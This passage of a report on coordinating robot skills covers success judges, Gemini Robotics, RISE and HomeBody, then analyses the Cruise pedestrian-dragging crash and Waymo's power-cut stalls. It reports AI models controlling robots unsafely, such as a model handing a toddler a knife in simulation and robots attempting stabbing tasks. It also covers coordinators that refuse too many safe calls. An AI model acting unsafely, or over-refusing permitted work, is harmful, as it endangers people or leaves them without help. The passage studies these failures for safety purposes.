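It also did not measure how often the judge accepts a failed skill. This error is more harmful because the coordinator moves on to the next skill as if the failed one had succeeded. The published records suggest it may be common. In the Easter egg task, the system counted nine successful attempts in one run, yet the person watching the videos found no completed step of the reference plan in any of the three runs. Over all ten tasks, the system counted 100 successful attempts in that round, while the progress scores amount to about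 18 completed steps in an average round. Repeated moves and valid steps outside the reference plan explain some of the difference, but it is unknown how much of the rest is due to the judge.

### Checking readiness for the next skill

The arm-reach test is part of the navigation skill's postcondition, so it is the same whatever comes next. Rui and colleagues propose a separate readiness check that depends on the next skill. The coordinator would advance from skill *s*ₜ to skill *s*ₜ₊₁ only if

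φₜ ∧ ρ(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here φₜ is the current skill's postcondition, ∧ means "and", and ρ is true if the next skill can start from the present state. If the next skill is a grasp, the object would have to be visible and within the gripper's reach. The same would apply to the handle if the next skill is opening a door. To place something in a container, the robot would have to be holding the object, and the container would have to be within reach and have a usable opening.

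In effect, ρ tests the next skill's precondition while the current skill can still continue. If the robot has stopped a metre short of the cup, the coordinator can keep it driving instead of starting a grasp that would fail. The check needs one template per type of skill, so nine skills need nine templates rather than a rule for each of the 81 ordered pairs.

Rui and colleagues have not tested this proposal, and their results suggest a limit to what it can achieve. At most handoffs, the robot ran out of time before reaching a suitable state, rather than the coordinator advancing too early. A readiness check can detect that failure but cannot correct it. The templates also rely on people's judgement of what a skill needs, and people may leave out something the policy depends on, such as the angle of the pot. SkillWrapper tries to learn this kind of condition from trial runs.

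The researchers therefore also recommend training skills from the states that other skills actually leave behind. More demonstrations of the usual kind may not be enough. *Don't Drop the BATON* cites tests in which changes left by earlier steps cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%, and thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop. Li and colleagues' Robo-COP system instead collects training examples from its own runs, including skills that succeeded before the run failed. It adopts a retrained policy only after checking that the robot has not become worse at its tasks or at skills it had already learned.

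### Planned motion between skills

If one skill does not end where the next can start, another program can move the robot between the two states. *Beyond Task and Motion Planning* (Hedegaard, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this approach Task and Skill Planning. A motion planner computes a collision-free path to a position from which the skill can start. After the skill runs, the planner computes a path from the robot's final position back to free space. The next skill also begins with a planned path, so it does not have to be able to start where the previous skill ended.

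This method suits skills such as wiping a whiteboard, where the robot has to keep pressing against the surface and cannot follow a path computed from geometry alone. The policy controls the wiping, and the planner only moves the robot to the board and away from it. The method needs a clear path to the start, a clear path away, and a skill that is safe while it runs.

Hedegaard and colleagues built the individual skills on a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Their planner found complete sequences for two tasks, fetching a bottle from a closed cabinet and erasing a whiteboard in another room. They had not yet run either sequence from start to finish, so they report no success rates. The best available evidence for the idea is indirect and comes from the tabletop tests, where returning the arm to its starting pose, a simple form of planned motion, removed most of the losses at handoffs.

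Task and Skill Planning also assumes that engineers know where each skill can start and end, which they often do not for a learned policy. And a planned path moves only the robot, so it cannot clear a plate that is now in the way. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* records the space the arm passes through when each skill runs alone. Before the next skill starts, a program checks whether an object lies in that space. If so, the robot moves the object out of the paths of both the current and the following skill. Engineers record each skill once, so they do not need to test every pair of skills as the library grows.

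Two other methods use the next skill's demonstrations as a guide. *AtomBridge* (2026) selects a suitable starting state from a demonstration and moves the robot there between skills. *SkillWeave* (2026) extends the end of the first skill, choosing movements that bring the robot closer to the states from which people demonstrated the second. It has a time limit in case the robot cannot reach those states. Neither method would work with a black-box skill supplied without its training data.

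### Enforced prerequisites in EmbodiedSkills

A coordinator based on a language model can also call a skill that makes no sense at that moment. In EmbodiedSkills, the model only proposes the next operation, and an ordinary program decides whether it may run. Work proceeds in six phases: observing, planning, checking readiness, acting, verifying the result and recovering from failure. The program allows an operation only if it belongs to the current phase and its prerequisites hold. Otherwise, the program blocks the operation and records why, so that the model can take this into account in its next decision.

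The program also tracks which information is out of date. Each burst of movement belongs to one image and one goal. If the robot has moved since the camera took the image, the program rejects the burst and the system has to take a new image. This prevents the model from starting a grasp based on where the cup was before the last movement.

These rules are stricter than a request in a prompt because the model cannot bypass them. However, many of them check information rather than the physical situation. The program can confirm that an image is recent and that a goal exists, but a recent image may still show a cup that is out of reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a proposal can name the wrong object and still pass every check.

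Their experiments also do not show how much the prerequisites help. The researchers removed the checks after each action, the separate instruction for each step or the repeated bursts of movement, and success fell each time, but they did not test a version without the prerequisites. Each of the 50 tasks also had its own policy, trained on the steps of that task. Unlike the skills in the BEHAVIOR-1K study, those policies had probably seen starting states much like the ones they met in the tests. On four other tasks, where the right action depends on what happened earlier, the same approach succeeded only 12.5% of the time.

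### Learning when to stop walking and start grasping

Another approach obtains the missing stop signal from the policy itself. Kee, Oh and colleagues do this in RISE, a system for humanoid robots described in *Learning Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Responsibility-Induced Specialized Experts for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Long demonstrations are hard to record on such robots because one fall can spoil the whole recording, so the researchers recorded walking and handling objects separately. Their data contained no examples of changing from one to the other.

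RISE has two networks that generate movements and a third that sets the weight of each. The two weights add up to 1. During training, whichever network better reproduces a demonstrated movement learns more from it, so one gradually specialises in walking and the other in using the arms and hands. Early in training, when neither is accurate, the system assigns movements according to whether the upper or the lower body is more active.

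The second network's weight is close to 1 while the robot is handling an object and close to 0 while it is walking. Towards the end of either activity, the robot slows down and the weight drifts towards the middle. RISE averages the weight over a short time to remove brief fluctuations. When the average enters a middle band, the system moves on to the next instruction in a fixed list. The same rule works between two consecutive handling steps, because the weight drifts to the middle and back.

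In simulated kitchen tasks with two to four steps, RISE succeeded in 87.3% of runs on average, compared with 73.6% for a version with a single movement network. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, with tasks of two to five steps, the averages were 50% and 30%. RISE did better even though only the single-network version had a person deciding when to change steps. But none of the comparisons tested the same policy with both human and automatic switching, so the results do not show how accurate the learned switching signal is.

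The signal also doesn't directly show whether the robot succeeded. A robot that has stopped moving with an empty hand may produce similar weights to one that has picked up the cup, and RISE would then move to the next instruction. Checking the camera image, as in the BEHAVIOR-1K study, could catch this mistake but would add some delay.

On the real robot, the hardest part was switching from walking to grasping. The first grasp was fairly reliable when a task began with it, but it failed more often after a walk, because the robot had stopped at a slightly wrong distance or angle and its demonstrations covered only a narrow range of positions.

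## General-purpose models directing robot skills: Gemini Robotics and HomeBody

RISE follows a fixed list of instructions, so it cannot choose a different step when a walk ends in the wrong place. A general-purpose VLM can choose each step during the task, as the language model in SayCan did, and recent VLMs can also follow the robot's movements on video. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics systems use such a model to direct a VLA. In HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, the general-purpose model calls a small library of skills directly, without a VLA.

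### A reasoning model with an action model as its tool

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's robotics team, describes a system with two models. The coordinator is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM with extra training in "embodied reasoning", which includes locating objects and estimating how far a task has progressed. A VLA called Gemini Robotics 1.5 provides the skills. The coordinator calls the VLA as a tool, much as it calls a web search, by sending it a request in ordinary language.

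If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, the coordinator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and selects clothes to take. It then sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA breaks this into movements of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe. Once the coordinator detects from the camera images that the jacket is packed, it sends the next instruction. If it detects success too early, the next step may begin while a sleeve is still hanging over the edge of the suitcase.

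Because the VLA accepts any sentence, the system has no fixed list of skills. This makes the robot flexible, but the skills have no contracts stating when they can start or how often they work. For a skill like "pack the rain jacket", the coordinator has to estimate both from images and general knowledge.

### Two coordinators with the same action model

The team tested the system on eight long tasks with two types of two-armed robot. Three tasks required a web search, for example to find out which foods suited someone with a nut allergy. In two others, the robot had to remember how objects were arranged and restore that arrangement later. Putting blocks in a drawer took nine steps. The team gave robots credit for completing part of a task.

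The VLA alone scored at most 44%, although it could write out intermediate steps for itself before moving. With ER 1.5 as coordinator, the same VLA often scored close to 80%. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general-purpose model that judged success in the BEHAVIOR-1K study, as coordinator. On the more complex tasks, the progress score with ER 1.5 was nearly twice the score with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often sub-tasks failed with each coordinator.

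| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as coordinator | ER 1.5 as coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a sub-task too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA did not complete the sub-task | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between the two totals. The VLA's failures also fell, although both systems used the same model. Chance, clearer instructions or better starting positions could explain this. The table has no category for handoffs, so a grasp that fails because the previous step left the arm in an awkward position counts as a VLA failure.

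A robot can have a progress score near 80% and still leave most tasks unfinished. If each sub-task failed 22% of the time, independently and with no chance of recovery, the robot would complete all nine sub-tasks of the block task in 11% of attempts.

### Following a skill on live video

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the coordinator that Google released in July 2026, receives a continuous video feed. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause between steps. With live video, it can also respond during a skill, detecting a spill or a slipping object soon after it happens and then adjusting the action or retrying the step. By comparison, the judge in the BEHAVIOR-1K study checked a skill only about every seven seconds.

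To do this, the coordinator has to estimate how far the skill has progressed. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 by having it sort video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a review of Google's figures, gives 46.2% for the best model from another company. Even at 57.4% accuracy, a coordinator that restarted a skill after a single low estimate would often interrupt one that was working.

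The coordinator could wait until several judgements agree. According to Utomo, ER 2 is 82.4% accurate at detecting from video whether a task has succeeded. If it wrongly detected success 17.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, two wrong detections in a row would occur only 3% of the time. But consecutive images look alike, so the same error is likely to recur. Waiting for several judgements also delays the coordinator's decision, since the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one image per second.

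A slow answer can be wrong by the time it arrives. In tests of the older ER 1.5, the Google team ran the model on five images per second and included its computing time in the score by counting the previous answer until a new one arrived. A model that took two seconds to detect that a cup was full would therefore be scored as wrong for those two seconds, even if its answer was right for the image it had received.

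Utomo also reports how well the coordinator performed when different operators carried out its instructions. ER 1.6 is the version from April 2026.

| Who or what carried out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A person operating the robot remotely | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| A VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| A VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% |

A skilled operator should miss fewer grasps than a VLA, so the coordinator probably causes much of the 26% shortfall in the top row. Its real share of the errors may be larger, because a person can work out what a vague instruction means. Better VLAs alone would therefore not make these systems reliable.

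### What an error of one second does

A coordinator that stops a skill part-way also has to identify the right moment to stop it. Hansen and Xu call this moment-finding and give the example of knowing when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, with a mean error of 0.96 seconds, and ran four times as fast as much larger models.

Suppose a robot pours coffee at 50 millilitres per second into a 250-millilitre cup and should stop at 200 millilitres. Stopping 0.96 seconds late would add another 48 millilitres and nearly fill the cup to the brim, while stopping 0.96 seconds early would leave only 152 millilitres in it. Because 0.96 seconds is an average, some errors will be longer, and a delay of 1.5 seconds would spill 25 millilitres. Pouring at 10 millilitres per second would reduce the average error to less than 10 millilitres, but would take 20 seconds instead of four.

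The robot could pour quickly at first and slow down near the end. It would then need a progress estimate only to decide when to slow down, and an error in that decision would matter less. A scale under the cup would be better, because a simple program could stop the pouring at the right weight without waiting for the VLM.

For a moving arm, the same error can be measured as a distance. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in 0.96 seconds, and needs another 5 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. If a person reached into its path 40 centimetres ahead, the arm would hit them before it began to brake. If a sensor triggered the brakes within 0.05 seconds, the arm would stop within 7.5 centimetres. The coordinator can have the robot work elsewhere while people are nearby, but a faster system has to prevent the collision.

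ER 2 can stop a humanoid robot when a person comes near and have it resume work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this function is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

### Action models for whole humanoids

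Google's earlier VLAs controlled only a humanoid's upper body. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced one that also controls the legs. In a demonstration, an Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf. A single model controlled both the walking and the grasping, so the robot did not have to switch between policies. Switching was the hardest part for RISE.

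The success rates that Utomo lists vary widely. Apollo 2 picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%. The two instructions are nearly identical, so a coordinator with no record of these rates could easily plan to replace a bulb, remove the old one and then fail to install the new one.

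Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Parada (2026) calls it Google's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model shifts a humanoid's balance as the robot steps, squats or bends, so that the robot can reach into cluttered spaces. Blanco (2026) reports that in a trial on a Mercedes-Benz production line, Apollo 2 robots succeeded in 96% of attempts at assembling kits of car parts and sorting mixed metal brackets.

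The factory result is much higher than the general pick-up rates from July, but the tasks are narrower. The 96% figure combines any errors by a coordinator with errors of movement, so it does not show which part of the system needs improvement. Whether 96% is good enough also depends on how often the robot acts. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes if 99% of its movements were correct. At 96%, the same robot would make 400 mistakes a day.

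### Refusing a call or asking for help

A coordinator can avoid some failures by not calling a skill. Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, tests this ability. Parada describes tests of whether the coordinator refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that the coordinator must enforce safety constraints and monitor the surroundings. In the light bulb example, a good coordinator might have the robot remove the old bulb and then ask a person to screw in the new one.

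An open-ended VLA can receive instructions that its developers never considered, so they cannot list the preconditions for each one in advance. The coordinator has to check these unwritten preconditions by predicting whether the task is possible. For example, it has to infer that the robot can lift an empty crate but not a full one.

Google's launch posts give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores, and the model card refers readers to a separate safety report. The posts do include results on two related benchmarks. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for ER 1.6. The score for detecting people within one metre rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. These are large improvements in four months, but a robot that follows explicit safety instructions can still fail to recognise a danger that nobody mentioned.

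A refusal rate alone is not enough to assess a coordinator, because a coordinator that refused every call would never allow an unsafe one. Suppose 1% of calls are unsafe, and the coordinator refuses 95% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 calls, it refuses 95 unsafe calls and lets 5 through. It also refuses 495 safe calls, so 84% of its refusals are mistaken. If each refusal leads to a request for help, the person who answers may soon start approving requests without looking.

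Tests by other groups suggest that recognising a danger and acting on it are separate abilities. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes AgentSafe, a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the systems tested perceived a hazard but did not produce a safe plan.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap when they gave five Claude models six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they answered in text, but much less safely when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. A coordinator's answers to written questions are therefore weak evidence about the calls it will make. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, but the researchers designed the situations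 to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

RoboHarm tested three AI models on five deliberately hazardous tasks using real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If each model attempted each task equally often, that model refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials. A refusal learned for one hazard may therefore not carry over to another. A program that blocks calls, as in EmbodiedSkills, could instead stop any call that would move a blade near a person.

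### HomeBody and its small skill library

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, ask whether a robot still needs a VLA between its motor skills and a capable general-purpose model. In their system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1 humanoid by calling skills for walking to a location, picking up an object, placing it, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. Each call specifies a target, and each skill returns a result. The skills can correct small errors and retry by themselves. If a skill still fails, Astra can choose a different step.

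The robot first explores the room, with Astra choosing where it goes. The robot records video, laser scans and its joint positions, and Astra uses these recordings to build a model of the room in a simulator. HomeBody also keeps selected images, so it can plan to use objects that are no longer in view. The researchers did not collect training data in the room or train any new policies for it.

Huh and colleagues demonstrated two tasks in a kitchen that was new to the system. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asked for medicine without saying where it was. HomeBody used its stored images to find the correct drawer. The robot opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine and threw away a carton with its left hand.

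These demonstrations show that a general-purpose model can arrange a few skills into a long household task without a VLA. They come without success rates or a count of failed attempts, so they do not show how often the system works. They also do not show whether a VLA would have done better in the same kitchen. Speed may be a problem, since the video of the robot taking an object from a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed.

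A team can test all five skills in HomeBody's small library and write a contract for each one, whereas a VLA that accepts any sentence has no complete list to test. The demonstrations did not measure this advantage. However, HomeBody can do only what its library allows. If a carton leaks, for example, Astra may infer that the floor needs wiping, but the robot has no wiping skill.

### Separate skills or one model

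The division between coordinator and skills could disappear if VLAs learn to plan or if general-purpose models learn to control movement, and both have begun to do so.

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the VLA wrote short descriptions of its next step as it worked. While an Apollo humanoid packed a bag, the description changed from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in the bag as soon as the robot grasped the ball, without a separate success detector. When a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the next description was to pick it up with the left hand. If a separate coordinator model had been choosing the steps, it would first have had to notice the slip and send a new instruction.

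Supporters of a single model can also argue that separate skills cause handoff failures, such as the grasp that left a moka pot tilted. A model trained on whole tasks could learn to pick up a jacket in a way that makes it easier to fold.

General-purpose models are starting to do the work of VLAs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which Astra outperformed leading VLAs at handling objects. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Rao (2026) shows Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon turning a fallen mug upright and putting a napkin inside it. Argon called simple functions such as "grasp", "place" and "move until contact", and checked a new camera image after each call.

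The strongest evidence for keeping two models is the rise from at most 44% to nearly 80% in the Gemini Robotics 1.5 tests. However, the VLA was smaller than the coordinator and optimised for movement, and three of the eight tasks needed a web search, which the coordinator handled. The tests therefore show that adding a larger model with more tools helps, but they don't show that a single model of the same total size with the same tools would do worse.

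Separate models are also easier to improve and control. Replacing ER 1.6 with ER 2 raised the score with a real VLA from 48.6% to 60.0%, and HomeBody's designers can replace Astra without changing the skills. When the coordinator has to call a skill by name, a program can block the call before the robot moves. The VLA's written descriptions make its behaviour easier to follow, but no other program has to approve them, so a safety program could limit the robot's speed or force but could not simply refuse the instruction to open a hot oven.

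Argon's demonstrations suggest skills may become smaller before they disappear. In the mug task, Rao's prompt lets Argon choose between 2 to 4 large calls, such as a complete grasp, and 8 to 20 small ones for finer control. Smaller calls give the model more chances to correct the movement, but each call takes time, and the model has to make more decisions correctly.

How much of a task each call covers can also depend on how serious an error would be. In another demonstration, Argon had a Spot robot step on a bin's pedal and drop a drinks can inside. Argon first practised the movements in a simulator. The prompt then required separate checks of the foot's position on the pedal and the hand's position over the bin before the robot released the can.

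## Robotaxis that ran a manoeuvre at the wrong moment

If Argon's checks had failed, the robot might have dropped a can beside the bin. Driverless taxis rely on similar checks before manoeuvres that can injure people. In two incidents in San Francisco, cars were able to perform a manoeuvre but misjudged when to start it. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath it. In December 2025, cars from its competitor Waymo waited at dark traffic lights for confirmation that they could cross.

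### Fallback manoeuvres and the monitor that starts them

A driverless car needs a simpler fallback behaviour for when normal driving fails or no longer seems safe. It might brake hard in its lane, slow down gradually or pull over. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the safest option.

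Runtime assurance means keeping a system safe through checks while it runs. Its best-known general design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches to the simple one in time to keep the system safe. A safety proof has to cover only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex controller can be a black-box skill.

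Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the car safe, and let Δ be the time between two checks. In state *x*, the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if

Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *R*

where Reach(*x*, Δ) contains every state the car could enter before the next check. If the car starts in *R* and the monitor applies this rule every time, the fallback always starts from a state it can handle.

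Suppose a car approaches a parked lorry at 10 metres per second, the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 10 metres to stop and covers one metre between checks, so the monitor must start braking when the gap falls to 11 metres. If the sensor overestimates the gap by two metres, braking starts with at most nine metres left, and the car hits the lorry at more than 3 metres per second even though the brakes and the switching rule both worked.

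The guarantee also fails if *R* is wrong. Braking in the lane prevents a collision with the lorry, but it is a poor fallback on a railway crossing. A car with several fallbacks needs a separate set for each one. The set for pulling over must exclude every state in which somebody is under the car.

### The collision at Fifth and Market Streets

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan crossed an intersection side by side. A pedestrian was crossing the street ahead against the signal. She had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

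| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
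| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body resists the motion |
| 5.8 s | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Exponent calculates that a braking command at −0.78 seconds would have prevented the car from touching her, but that a reasonable human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman is more critical of the car because it accelerated while she was still crossing its lane and did not treat the Nissan's collision beside it as a warning. There is less disagreement about the second movement. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

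### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or had it pull over. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The software located the impact from the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's laser sensors detected only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

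The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this order could have left it in place. But the car's map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car drove off to find another. Exponent calls the misread collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. On this account, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had read the collision correctly or the map had been right.

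The collision rules treated any object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user. The software was therefore already applying the rules for a pedestrian, but it had the pedestrian's location wrong. Better recognition of the pedestrian as a person would not have changed the decision.

The pullover worked as Cruise had designed it. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Quinn Emanuel reports that Cruise's cars would look for a place to stop for up to 100 feet, or about 30 metres, so this car could have dragged the pedestrian five times as far. A thousand successful pullovers on clear roads would not have revealed the danger. A formal proof like the one for the race car would not have covered it either, because the manoeuvre began in a state that no valid precondition would allow. The software wrongly estimated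 that the state was inside the pullover's safe set *R*.

A check during the manoeuvre could have reduced the harm. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. A monitor for mechanical faults eventually ended the pullover, because the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The car then took three seconds to stop. If wheel slip straight after a collision had triggered an emergency stop, the car would have begun braking two seconds earlier.

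### Learned and programmed parts

Exponent describes the model that predicted the movements of people and vehicles as an end-to-end deep-learning system. The collision response, by contrast, began when signals from several sensors passed a varying threshold. The software then registered a collision, assigned it a severity level and selected a stopping manoeuvre. Cruise blacked out much of the description of perception and planning, so readers of the public version cannot tell whether a learned component got the pedestrian's position wrong.

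The decision to pull over therefore seems to have come from a programmed rule acting on wrong information. Adding programmed rules to a learned driving system does not remove this risk. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a newer General Motors design in which guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins limit the paths a learned model proposes. Those guardrails could still approve a dangerous path if the car's picture of its surroundings left out a person.

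### The recall

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems to update the part that detects collisions and chooses the response. According to the recall report, the update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

The recall report does not give the new rule. Cruise may have programmed its cars to stay still after any collision with a person, which would make the precondition for pulling over stricter. Or it may only have improved the way they locate an impact, in which case the precondition would be unchanged and another error in locating a person could have the same result.

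Koopman recommends that before any movement, the car should have established the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it. After a collision, it should also wait briefly for remote staff. In this case, the wait would have been short, because staff in Arizona had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way. They might still have given the wrong answer, since they first described the crash as a "minor collision".

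More driving would have been a slow way to find the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If such collisions occur at random, then at the higher rate the probability of driving five million miles without one is e^(−5/10), or 61%, and at the lower rate it is e^(−5/100), or 95%. Engineers would have been more likely to find the fault by listing everything that must be true before a car moves after a collision and asking how each item could be wrong.

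### Waymo's cars in the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car first sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it could go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing with the state regulator that a car waits for a reply after sending such a request.

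This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at the intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it does not measure how often a car was waiting for an answer at a dark light. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases, which fits the figure of more than 60 cars in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Most of the stopped cars could evidently still drive, and those waiting at dark lights needed only an answer to continue.

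The effect on emergency services is less clear. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo's representative as saying that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Wang reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, a supervisor described video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

A queue like this can form suddenly. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, hardly any car waits when 15 arrive each minute. When 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Tests with one car would not reveal this, and Waymo notes that the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The remote staff were a shared resource, like the drone's motion system in ONERA's take-off contract, except that hundreds of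 cars needed them at once.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a whole region as having lost power. By the March hearing, cars in a marked region no longer had to contact remote staff before crossing at a dark light.

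This change makes sense because the region's status affects how reliable a car's own observation is. Suppose the software reports "dark" for every light that is out, and also for one working light in 1,000. On an ordinary day, when perhaps one light in 1,000 is out, about half of these reports are wrong, so confirmation is valuable. If 90% of the lights in a region are out, only about one report in 9,000 is wrong. But when the power returns, about half the reports are wrong again, and if the region is still marked, the cars will not request confirmation. The mark therefore has to be updated as soon as the lights go out or come back on.

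### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Cruise's car started its manoeuvre too readily, and Waymo's cars held theirs back too long. A simple calculation covers both cases. Let *p* be the probability that moving causes harm, *H* the size of that harm and *W* the cost of waiting. Moving has the lower expected cost only if *pH* < *W*, or

*p* < *W*/*H*

If dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, a car should pull over at once only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 100,000. Cruise's car had just hit someone and lost track of her, so there was no basis for assuming the chance was that low. A car that stops at a traffic light that is out and then takes its turn is much less likely to hurt anyone, and waiting does more harm with each vehicle held up behind it, especially a fire engine.

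Whether the car should wait also depends on whether it will get new information in the meantime. A few seconds after the crash, remote staff could perhaps have noticed the pedestrian in the video. In the power cut, an answer after ten minutes would usually only have confirmed what the car had already detected.

Efforts to reduce one of these harms can increase the other. Before the crash, San Francisco officials and the press had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to clear the lane without waiting for help.

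### Wrong answers and unsafe stops in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a response much closer to the one Koopman recommends. The car stopped and stayed in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had minor injuries and had already walked to the kerb herself, so the decision was easier than the one in San Francisco.

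Remote staff can also tell a car to proceed when it was right to stop. Eleven days earlier, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo could require a second opinion whenever an agent's answer contradicts what the car's cameras detect, which would add a delay only in those few cases.

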